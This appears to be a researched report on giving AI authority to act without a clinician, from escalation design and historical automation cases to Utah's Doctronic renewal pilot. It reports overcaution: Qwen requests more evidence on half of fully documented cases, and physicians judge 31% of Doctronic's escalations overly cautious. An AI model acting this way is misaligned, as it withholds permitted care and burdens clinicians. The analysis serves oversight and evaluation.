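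Some escalation rules don't depend on the AI's confidence. A hospital can send every warfarin request to a clinician, however sure the AI is. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company Altitude, would also escalate patients who aren't improving on schedule, for example those who haven't reached the first treatment milestone after 8 weeks for high blood pressure or 16 weeks for type 2 diabetes. This could catch some errors the AI was confident about, but only after weeks of poor treatment, and the company has not yet tested it on patients.

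### Should the AI decide, ask or defer?

A language model can ask for more information instead of deciding or escalating. Yang and Wu (2026) tested this in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* with 50 synthetic patients. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence about each patient, for a total of 200 situations. The model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer to a clinician. They did not tell the model how much evidence was missing.

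| Model | Decided | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% |

At least two of the models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. A hospital that switched models could therefore change its clinicians' workload, even with the same patients.

Yang and Wu define an unsafe premature decision as a wrong diagnosis that the model gives before it has all the evidence. They report the rate only for Qwen, in a simpler version of the test where it could either decide or abstain. Qwen made such decisions in 23 of the 150 situations with incomplete evidence (15.3%). It abstained in 57, so it was wrong in about a quarter of the other 93.

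Letting Qwen ask for information did not make it safer overall. Its error rate on the cases it decided rose from 23.4% to 27.8%, even though it ultimately decided fewer cases (54%, down from 68.5%), which should have been easier. By subtraction, 28 of its wrong diagnoses came from situations that began with incomplete evidence, up from 23. These increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the error rate fell, as it is supposed to under selective autonomy.

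Extra information may have led Qwen to give a diagnosis more often without making its diagnoses more accurate. When it chose which piece of evidence to see, it gave a diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 57% when it got a random piece, a difference of borderline statistical significance. About two-thirds of its diagnoses were correct in both cases.

These rates shouldn't be applied to real patients. The cases were synthetic, the models chose from a fixed list of diagnoses, GPT ran with its reasoning switched off, and nobody had established when deferring was the right choice. Stronger models would probably make fewer wrong diagnoses, but a developer would still have to test whether they escalate the right cases.

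### What would prescribers require?

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians. Few supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. Support was 5% or less for refills of high-risk drugs and for new prescriptions of any kind.

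The survey then described a system that stops and sends a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. Of those who answered, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without this safeguard. That group may include people who oppose AI prescribing altogether, so the figure doesn't show how many would permit it with the safeguard. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that even calibrated escalation did not get broad support.

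The clinicians also rated calibrated escalation safer than no escalation, and uncalibrated escalation less safe than none. An unreliable safeguard can be worse than none if it makes people less careful. But the survey's definition didn't explain what calibration means, so some respondents may simply have preferred the word "calibrated".

Clinicians wanted different information depending on why the AI was unsure. If several drugs were reasonable, 71% wanted a summary of the options with the AI's confidence in each. If the AI's training data included few similar patients, only 36.9% wanted this summary, and 46.9% wanted just the patient's clinical data. It makes sense to withhold the AI's suggestion in the second case, because automation bias could lead the clinician to accept a poorly supported guess. However, the AI has to distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty, and real cases often involve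 both.

Clinicians disagreed about who should set the confidence threshold, but only 5.3% chose the AI company. Most respondents came from one university-affiliated hospital system, so the percentages may not represent US prescribers.

LaRocco and colleagues argue that the safeguards they recommend would make an autonomous prescriber resemble a heavily supervised advisory tool. That depends on coverage, the share of cases the AI handles alone. At 80% coverage, four out of five prescriptions would take effect without a clinician reviewing them first.

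### When the AI escalates too much

A very cautious AI can recreate the workload that autonomy was meant to remove. In Yang and Wu's test, Qwen asked for more information on half of the patients even when it had all the available evidence. In a clinic, those requests would go to a person.

Escalation can improve review by giving clinicians a set of requests with a higher share of errors. In the earlier example, 9% of the 2,000 riskiest requests would be wrong, compared with 2% of all requests. If the AI escalates 5,000 instead, the share falls to 3.9%, and reviewers with the same number of hours have only 40% as much time for each request. A lower share of errors and less time per request also encourage alert fatigue.

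The next table uses the reviewer from the earlier examples, who catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 0.5% of its correct decisions. The last column assumes a rushed reviewer catches only 40%.

| Errors per 10,000 requests | Escalate 2,000 | Escalate 5,000, same care | Escalate 5,000, rushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors in requests it decides | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| AI errors the reviewer misses | 72 | 78 | 117 |
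| Correct decisions the reviewer spoils | 9 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 101 | 107 | 146 |

Escalating more requests makes the total slightly worse even if the reviewer stays just as careful, because the extra 3,000 requests contain few errors to catch. If an AI error does ten times as much harm as a reviewer's error, escalating 5,000 requests becomes the better choice, with 854 units of harm instead of 929. But if the reviewer is rushed, the harm rises to 1,244 units. The best cut-off therefore depends on both the AI's accuracy and how many cases clinicians can review properly.

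One breast clinic took this into account from the start. It used Mirai, the AI from the earlier simulation of unread mammograms, to choose which women should get their results and any further imaging on the same day. According to HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup*, the team first tested cut-offs on more than 114,000 old scans to find one that would catch enough high-risk cases without overwhelming the clinic. Mirai then flagged 525 of more than 4,100 women (12.7%). Among women who turned out to have cancer, the average time to biopsy fell from more than two months to less than ten days.

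A missed case matters less there, because Mirai only decided who went first. A prescribing service that runs short of reviewers may be tempted to relax its cut-off until its staff can handle the escalations, but the AI would then be deciding requests where its confidence is lower. If the service can't hire more reviewers, accepting fewer requests or limiting the AI to drugs that rarely require escalation would be safer.

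## What happened when earlier systems were given authority to act?

Software had the authority to act in medicine and aviation well before 2026. A hospital system blocked a dangerous pair of drugs, a camera system diagnosed eye disease, insulin pumps set their own doses, and fighter jets pulled themselves out of dives. In three of the four cases, designers gave the software control because people were missing or ignoring warnings. The eye system was meant for patients who weren't getting eye exams at all.

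### A block on two drugs

The warfarin example from the first section has a real counterpart. From August 2006 to February 2007, two University of Pennsylvania hospitals ran a randomized trial of ways to stop clinicians from combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. It included 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians. For half, a pharmacist phoned to warn of the bleeding risk, as was the hospitals' normal practice, and for the rest, the ordering software refused to process the second drug.

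Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, report that clinicians could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the second method only seven times. Penn Medicine calls the design a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could lift the block only by a deliberately inconvenient method.

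The case for the block looked unusually strong, but it rested on evidence that the drug combination was dangerous. Nobody had measured what would happen to patients when software blocked the order. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called the interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The university's ethics board at first rejected the study because it thought the block was so sure to work that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

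The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block. In the other group, where the software only recorded when it would have given an alert, it happened in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%). After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

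Four patients in the group with the block went without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill and needed it to prevent infection, didn't get it. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial early.

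The block delayed or prevented necessary treatment for four of the 52 patients involved, or about 8% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 19%). Per alert, the rate was only about 2% (four of 194), because many alerts were repeats for the same patient. The researchers counted only consequences that were likely or definitely due to the block, so the true figure could be higher.

Stopping the trial wasn't obviously the right decision. The block raised the share of desired responses by 44 percentage points. If the same was true per patient, it kept about 23 of the 52 patients off the combination. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 2% of those 23 would otherwise have had a serious bleed. In that case the block prevented about half a bleed and caused four delays, so it was worthwhile if a serious bleed does more than about nine times as much harm as a delay. That seems plausible for delays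 that left no trace in the patient's record. However, the next delay might have killed someone, and the hospitals could go back to pharmacists' calls, which rarely changed the order but didn't block treatment.

Strom and Schinnar accept that the trial doesn't show whether the benefits outweighed the harms. That would have required checking which patients who received both drugs went on to bleed. The trial instead measured whether clinicians obeyed the software, and the block did very well on that measure.

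Clinicians' ability to get around the block limited the harm, as did the investigators' monthly checks for the specific delays they feared. The board had required these checks before it approved the study. Without them, a hospital would probably have seen only that dangerous orders had fallen sharply. Afterwards the hospitals kept the pharmacists' calls. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

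A 2018 systematic review by Powers and colleagues found that hard stops still have a role. According to EHRIntelligence, the reviewers warned that hospitals need to assess possible harms and involve users throughout the design. Clinicians in one of the reviewed studies accepted hard stops well, probably because they saw few of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a later systematic review, found support from randomized trials only for alerts that interrupt clinicians, but it also cited the Pennsylvania delays as a warning.

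### A camera that diagnoses eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Treatment works best early, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, but fewer than half of patients get them on schedule. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

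A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. If the pictures aren't good enough, the software prompts the staff to retake them, and after three failed attempts they widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try again. Once the pictures are good enough, the software reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy, but it can't prescribe or provide treatment. Patients with a positive result should see an eye specialist.

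Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested IDx's diagnostic system at ten primary care sites on 900 people with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). The staff who took the photographs had never done this before and received four hours of training. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

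The trial measured the accuracy of the software and clinic together against a diagnosis that experts made from better information, rather than against a treating doctor's judgment. Certified photographers took a second set of pictures in stereo, covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with scans that show swelling in its layers. Three expert readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the AI's answers.

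| | Target for the measured result | Level the test had to rule out | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% or lower | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% or lower | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

The system beat its targets for both sensitivity and specificity. The trial gives good evidence that the sensitivity is above 75%, but much weaker evidence that it is above 85%, since the true figure could plausibly be 82%. The specificity result is clearer, because even the lower end of its confidence interval is above the target.

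The AI missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, and nearly all of those it missed were milder cases. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 people, and the AI missed one of them. When the researchers added the scans, the count rose to 51, and the AI missed four. It found all 16 people with the most advanced form. But because the photographs showed only 38 sight-threatening cases, the true sensitivity for them could be as low as 86%.

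An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. The ten-point drop probably came from better reference images, less experienced photographers, and patients who had not been selected for clear pictures. A developer who relied on the laboratory result would have expected the AI to miss 3 cases in 100, but it missed about 13.

The AI couldn't read the pictures of 33 out of 852 people (about 4%), even after extra attempts. Ten of the 33 had retinopathy that needed attention. If a clinic sends all 33 to a specialist, those patients lose only time. If the clinic treats "no result" as "no disease", sensitivity falls to about 83% (173 of 208 cases).

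Whether a sensitivity of 87% is good enough depends on what care patients would get otherwise. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which eye doctors who examined the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. If half of patients were examined by doctors who found 73% of cases, the doctors would find 365 of every 1,000 people with the disease. The AI would find about as many if clinics used it on only 42% of patients, and 872 if they used it on everyone. These sensitivities come from different studies, and a referral helps only patients who go to the specialist, but the advantage of reaching more people is large.

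An eye doctor looking for retinopathy might also notice other diseases, which the AI in the trial isn't designed to report. It didn't flag 6 of the 11 people whose optic nerve had a shape that can indicate glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with signs that can precede macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 people in the main analysis might have had glaucoma and gone without a referral. These cases don't count as errors in the sensitivity figure, because the system gave the right answer about retinopathy.

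Follow-up exams limit the harm from the AI's errors. When the AI wrongly flags a healthy person, as it did for 65 of 621 in the trial, a specialist examines the patient before anyone treats them. A missed case is more serious, but people with no or mild disease should return every year, and most of those the AI missed had time to be diagnosed at a later screening. However, many patients don't return, so they lose this protection.

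The company later renamed the system LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to the manufacturer. The manufacturer also accepts legal liability for the system's diagnoses by contract, which the review calls exceptional. The number of clinics doesn't measure the system's accuracy. In ordinary use nobody takes a second set of reference photographs, so a clinic can't tell how many of its "no disease" results are wrong.

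Developers have instead run more trials. When the manufacturer adapted its AI to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two, it ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three further trials of a competing product, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. Testing each product and camera separately is sensible, but it can't replace checking a sample of negative results in the clinics that use the products.

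### From glucose alarms to automatic insulin

An insulin dose may need to change within minutes, whereas an eye clinic can wait weeks for a specialist. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and must take it by injection or pump. Too much can make them unconscious within hours, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Either error can kill, so designers couldn't make an automated dosing system safe just by having it do less.

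The earliest continuous glucose sensors only sounded an alarm. In *Response to Nocturnal Alarms Using a Real-Time Glucose Sensor* (2005), Buckingham, Block and colleagues filmed 20 children and teenagers with diabetes overnight. The patients woke to 29% of individual alarms, or 66% when a cluster of alarms is counted as one event. They missed the others because they were asleep, not because of alert fatigue or automation bias, but the result is the same as when a clinician ignores a correct alert.

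Manufacturers then let the pump stop insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell to a preset level. The pump couldn't give extra insulin. If the sensor was wrong, the patient would lose up to two hours of background insulin, which usually raises glucose but is unlikely to cause an emergency by itself.

In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) spent three months testing pumps that automatically stop insulin when glucose falls below a threshold. All 247 participants had a sensor and a pump, but only about half had this feature. That group had 31.8% fewer episodes of low glucose at night. Four people in the other group had a severe episode, and nobody with automatic stopping did. Average glucose over the three months changed about equally in both groups, so stopping insulin didn't noticeably worsen overall control.

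Automatic dosing was the next step. In 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which adjusted background insulin every few minutes, although patients still had to enter their meals. Later systems could also give extra doses when glucose was high. One of them, Tandem's Control-IQ, gives at most one automatic correction an hour and only 60% of the dose it calculates. It holds back the other 40% as a margin for error because it can give more insulin an hour later if the first dose is too small, but it can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

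In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) compared this kind of automatic dosing with the use of a sensor and an ordinary pump. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% among the 112 people with automatic dosing and stayed at 59% among the 56 others. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points amounts to more than two and a half hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose, but one person with automatic dosing developed ketoacidosis.

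A pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so pumps for 112 people would make nearly six million in six months. Nobody could review each decision, but that isn't necessary because its effect soon shows up in the patient's glucose. The rule of three doesn't apply to these decisions because they aren't independent. The sensor is also an imperfect check on the dose, because if it reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin and the same faulty reading makes the result look acceptable.

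The best-known recalls concerned the equipment around the dosing software. In 2020 the FDA announced a recall of 322,005 Medtronic pumps because a ring that holds the cartridge in place could break, causing the pump to deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic had received reports of 2,175 injuries and one death. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down sooner than its user expected. The FDA counted 224 injuries.

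A trial of 112 people can measure a ten-point gain in glucose control but is unlikely to reveal a part that breaks in a small share of pumps. Many pumps use the same part or app, so one fault can affect thousands of people at once. An error rate for dosing decisions alone would not have included either problem.

### A jet that pulls itself out of a dive

Pilots also crash undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn or can no longer tell which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* states that such crashes cause 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Fighters already had warning systems, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, however accurate it is. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) notes that most of these systems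 depend on the pilot reacting, and that a large further drop in crashes would require a system that takes control.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to pull away when a collision is imminent. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it.

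The designers ranked three requirements:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the jet or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation, and act only when that is necessary to prevent a collision.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Putting collisions last makes sense even in a collision avoidance system, because a fighter pilot flies toward the ground on purpose many times in a career, and an automatic climb in the middle of an attack could be dangerous. Pilots who expected that would presumably switch the system off. The ranking therefore allows some crashes in order to keep unwanted recoveries very rare.

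Acting at the last moment also rules out nearly all the innocent explanations, which are what make most drug alerts wrong. Ten seconds before a diving aircraft would hit the ground, many pilots are about to pull up by themselves. When there is barely time left to pull up, hardly any pilot who is awake and aware of the danger would still be diving. Waiting therefore raises the system's positive predictive value, but leaves less time to save the aircraft. Drug orders have no similar moment when nearly all the innocent explanations disappear.

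The US Air Force had extensive test evidence before it put the system into service. *F-16 Reference* describes 29 flights in 1998, with more than 350 test maneuvers such as dives at mountainsides. One of their two aims was to find situations where the system might get in a pilot's way. A later program ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, the chance that a recovery fails is probably below 0.18%, at least in situations like those the test pilots created. That number doesn't measure how often the system would act when it shouldn't.

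According to Airman Magazine, the system worked fully in the early 1990s, but the program stopped because of data on crashes by disoriented pilots. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the earlier analysis and found that it counted accidents without dividing them by flying hours. After accounting for them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who were incapacitated or reacted too late. The system entered service in late 2014. Some pilots presumably died before then in crashes it could have prevented, but accident reports don't record such deaths as a result of caution.

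Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. In one case, a student fainted in a turn and his jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor called for him to recover but got no response, and then the aircraft rolled upright by itself. Around 2016, the Air Force predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, a number that Lockheed Martin's count has already passed. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel is now buying the system for its own F-16s.

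Experts disagree about which incidents count as saves. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s. The Air Force Safety Center considered all three saves, while Lockheed Martin counted only one. In 2016, an F-22 pilot heard the warning at 1,540 feet above the sea and recovered without the automatic maneuver. The Safety Center called it a save because the pilot was disoriented and would probably have gone lower, or hit the water, without the warning. That may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

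The F-22 version is also simpler. It uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, whereas the F-16 version follows the terrain. Dropping below that minimum doesn't prove that a crash was coming, so incidents are harder to classify afterwards.

A list of saves has the same gap that Mapes found in the accident data. Judging the system would also require the number of hours flown with it, the unwanted recoveries, and the crashes it failed to prevent. The U.S. Air Force (2021) concluded that the pilot of an F-16 that crashed in Michigan in December 2020 had failed to recover from spatial disorientation. A crash like this is evidence against Auto GCAS only if the jet had the system and it was working, and only about two-thirds of F-16s had it when Popular Science reported on it.

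### Why did the simplest system do worst?

The hard stop was the only one of the four systems that an ethics board shut down, even though it was the simplest and had the narrowest rule.

| | Drug block | Eye screening | Automatic insulin | Ground-collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Block one pair of drugs | Detect one disease | Keep glucose in a range | Avoid the ground |
| Reversing a wrong action | Easy, once someone notices the missing drug | Specialist can dismiss a referral, but a miss waits for the next examination | Nobody can remove a dose, but the pump can reduce later ones and the patient can eat sugar | Pilot regains control in seconds |
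| Time for a person to decide | Usually minutes or hours | Days or weeks | Minutes, day and night | Seconds at most |
| Finding the correct answer | Reviewers must judge whether the patient needed both drugs | Experts can grade better images | Glucose shows the effect within hours, if the sensor is right | Flight data usually show it, with some disputes |

A decision can follow a simple rule without being narrow. A better test of narrowness is whether the system has the information that would change the answer. The software could identify the two drugs perfectly, but whether to withhold one depended on how urgently the patient needed it, and the software didn't have that information. By contrast, the retinal photographs contain most of what is needed to diagnose retinopathy, and a jet's position, speed and terrain map are nearly enough to determine whether it will hit the ground.

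Reversing an action also depends on somebody noticing it. A phone call was enough to undo the drug block, but two patients still went three days without a drug. A pilot knows at once when a jet pulls up, but a patient who doesn't receive an antibiotic may feel no different, and each clinician may assume that a colleague has dealt with it.

The strongest reason to remove the person is the need to act before a person can respond. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, however it is designed. A sleeping child wakes to some glucose alarms but misses many. Doctors ordering antibiotics are awake, and a pharmacist has time to call them. Giving software control because people respond badly to warnings is much harder to justify when a better warning or a better reviewer is available. Renewing a prescription is like the drug block in this respect, because an hour's delay rarely matters.

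Measuring outcomes can show whether a system works, but only if the right outcomes are measured. The drug trial measured success precisely, and the block scored four times as high as the pharmacists' calls, but a separate search found patients who had gone without treatment. The insulin trials avoided this measurement problem by tracking both kinds of harm, low glucose and ketoacidosis, in the same patients.

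The three more successful systems also limited what any one action could do. The eye system can only refer, the early pumps could only pause insulin for two hours, and Auto GCAS makes one maneuver and then returns control. Their developers widened this authority slowly or not at all. Four cases can't prove that such limits made these systems more successful, especially since a system that fails early is less likely to leave a long record. But limits do reduce the harm an undiscovered error can do, which is valuable when the tests are too small to rule out rare failures.

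### How rare are mature systems that act?

In *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027) looked for systems with authority to act in remote patient monitoring and assisted living, where technologies such as wearable sensors, fall detectors and care robots track people's health at home. They reviewed 93 systems from papers published between 2018 and early 2026, and rated each on how much it does without a person and how far its developers have tested it.

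| What the system does | Number of systems | In sustained real-world use |
|---|---|---|
| Collects or relays data, or makes predictions, without supporting a decision | 4 | 0 |
| Analyzes, alerts or recommends | 67 | 4 |
| Prepares or triggers an action that a person must authorize or supervise | 14 | 0 |
| Acts within set rules without immediate confirmation | 8 | 0 |

All four systems in sustained use were advisory, including one for people with heart failure and one that monitors breathing after a lung transplant. Only two of the eight systems that act without confirmation had reached a pilot or a test with real users. One was a platform for patient monitoring and mental health, and the other controlled devices in the home.

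Sustained use was rare for every kind of system. All four mature systems were among the 71 that don't prepare or take action, but there would be about a one in three chance of that even if whether a system acts made no difference. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that acting systems are much harder to bring into routine care. Ragusa and colleagues plausibly suggest that acting systems may be harder to adopt because these systems need stronger oversight and have to fit into clinical work. But they present the pattern as descriptive and don't claim that autonomy caused it.

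The map also covers only part of medicine. Its searches focused on remote care and assistive robots and excluded surgical robots, so it provides little evidence about eye clinics or hospital prescribing. It counts systems described in research papers, so it may miss commercial products that developers never wrote up.

ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, reached the market by avoiding clinical decisions. It starts conversations and gives reminders throughout the day without waiting for approval, but mistakes in these actions would do little harm. Its makers sell it as a consumer device that isn't intended to diagnose, treat or manage illness, and users can choose to share a weekly report with their clinicians.

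Systems in this field have not clearly gained more authority over time. Those that prepare or take action made up 26% of systems from 2018 to 2020, 14% from 2021 to 2023, and 27% from 2024 to early 2026. Machine learning became more common in the middle period, but most of those systems still sent their predictions to a person.

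## What evidence are regulators accepting for AI that acts without a clinician?

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions and physicians withdraw in stages. The AI belongs to Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test a product. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement*, which the state and Doctronic signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

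The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The approximately 190 eligible drugs range from vitamin D and melatonin to antidepressants, heart drugs and the blood thinner apixaban.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer dose or schedule. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests, then decides whether to renew. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the price as $4.

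The agreement sets out three phases of physician review:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals to the pharmacy itself, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Autonomous action therefore begins in phase two. A physician still looks at every case, but the patient may already have the drug.

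### Is it 250 patients or 250 per drug class?

Press accounts describe a stricter rule than the agreement does. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic repeated this in November. The agreement refers only to the first 250 patients and does not mention drug classes. A commentary in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), describes the rule as the agreement does.

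The signed agreement sets the review requirement at 250 patients in total, though Doctronic may have chosen to review more. The state can amend the plan in writing.

The drug list has at least nine classes, so the stricter rule would mean reviewing at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Under the actual rule, 250 patients spread evenly over the list would be fewer than two per drug, and the AI could reach phase two without a physician having checked any renewals of apixaban.

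The agreement also sets no figure that the AI has to reach on any of its metrics before physicians step back. The phase one metrics are how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy successfully. Later phases add escalation rates, patient satisfaction and speed.

Utah did set such figures for its second renewal pilot, with Legion Health. Legion's AI renews psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, and must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce says physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the renewal, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

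Legion's first threshold allows up to four disagreements with physicians in 250 requests. An AI whose decisions physicians dispute 3% of the time has only about a one in eight chance of passing. But an AI that just passes could still have a true disagreement rate as high as 3.7%, and the test measures agreement with physicians rather than errors.

### The study Doctronic offered

In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

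The AI and the clinician gave different diagnoses in about 95 visits, but their treatment plans differed in only four. So in at least 91 visits, they diagnosed different conditions but chose plans that the study counted as aligned. This can happen in urgent care, where many infections are treated with the same rest and fluids. It also means that a plan could count as aligned even when the AI had misdiagnosed the patient.

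More importantly, the study tested a different task, which was working out the cause of an urgent-care patient's new symptom. A patient who wants more blood pressure pills may feel fine. The danger is a change that nobody has mentioned, such as declining kidney function, and urgent-care visits can't show whether the AI would detect it.

Experts who reviewed the visits with different diagnoses judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them. This is some evidence that the AI was competent at diagnosis, but it is not evidence about renewals.

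### What happened when physicians checked the renewals?

The pilot has produced more relevant evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months, which the state published in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which went to a second physician. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

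The AI didn't approve the other 28% of requests. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. The sample was small, but the percentages imply the following for every 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
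| Renew | Neither physician accepted the renewal | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic. That figure counts a renewal as agreement if either of two physicians agreed with the AI. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

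If the second physician had reviewed every renewal and been as likely as the first to question one, each would have questioned 9% of renewals, including the same 3%. At least one would have questioned 15%, and both would have accepted the other 85%. The reported acceptance rate could therefore be 97% if it counts renewals that at least one physician accepted, 91% if it uses only one physician's reviews, or 85% if both had to accept.

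On the same assumption, the two physicians would agree with each other about 88% of the time. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, which states that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That counts in the AI's favor, since some doctors would want more information even if the AI were flawless. If Legion's reviewers differ as much as Doctronic's, a flawless AI could fail a 98% test that counts only the first reviewer.

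But agreement between reviewers doesn't make the remaining 3% acceptable. In the earlier example, which used invented values for harm, the threshold for renewing a blood pressure drug without review was about 0.1%. An AI with a 3% rate of double objections would meet that threshold only if at most one in 30 of those objections identified a real error.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged the information that the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician reading its summary wouldn't know about it either. But the reviewers questioned 9% of renewals, so they weren't approving them automatically.

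Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians found so many escalations overcautious. That could spare patients needless delays. But the AI would then decide cases that it now escalates as too risky, so the old agreement figures would no longer apply. Doctronic would need to test the new cut-off on new patients.

### The figures through September

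In October 2026 the Utah radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is at most 26%, compared with 72% in the earlier results. The two percentages probably have different denominators, because many people may start a request without finishing it or ask for a drug that isn't on the list.

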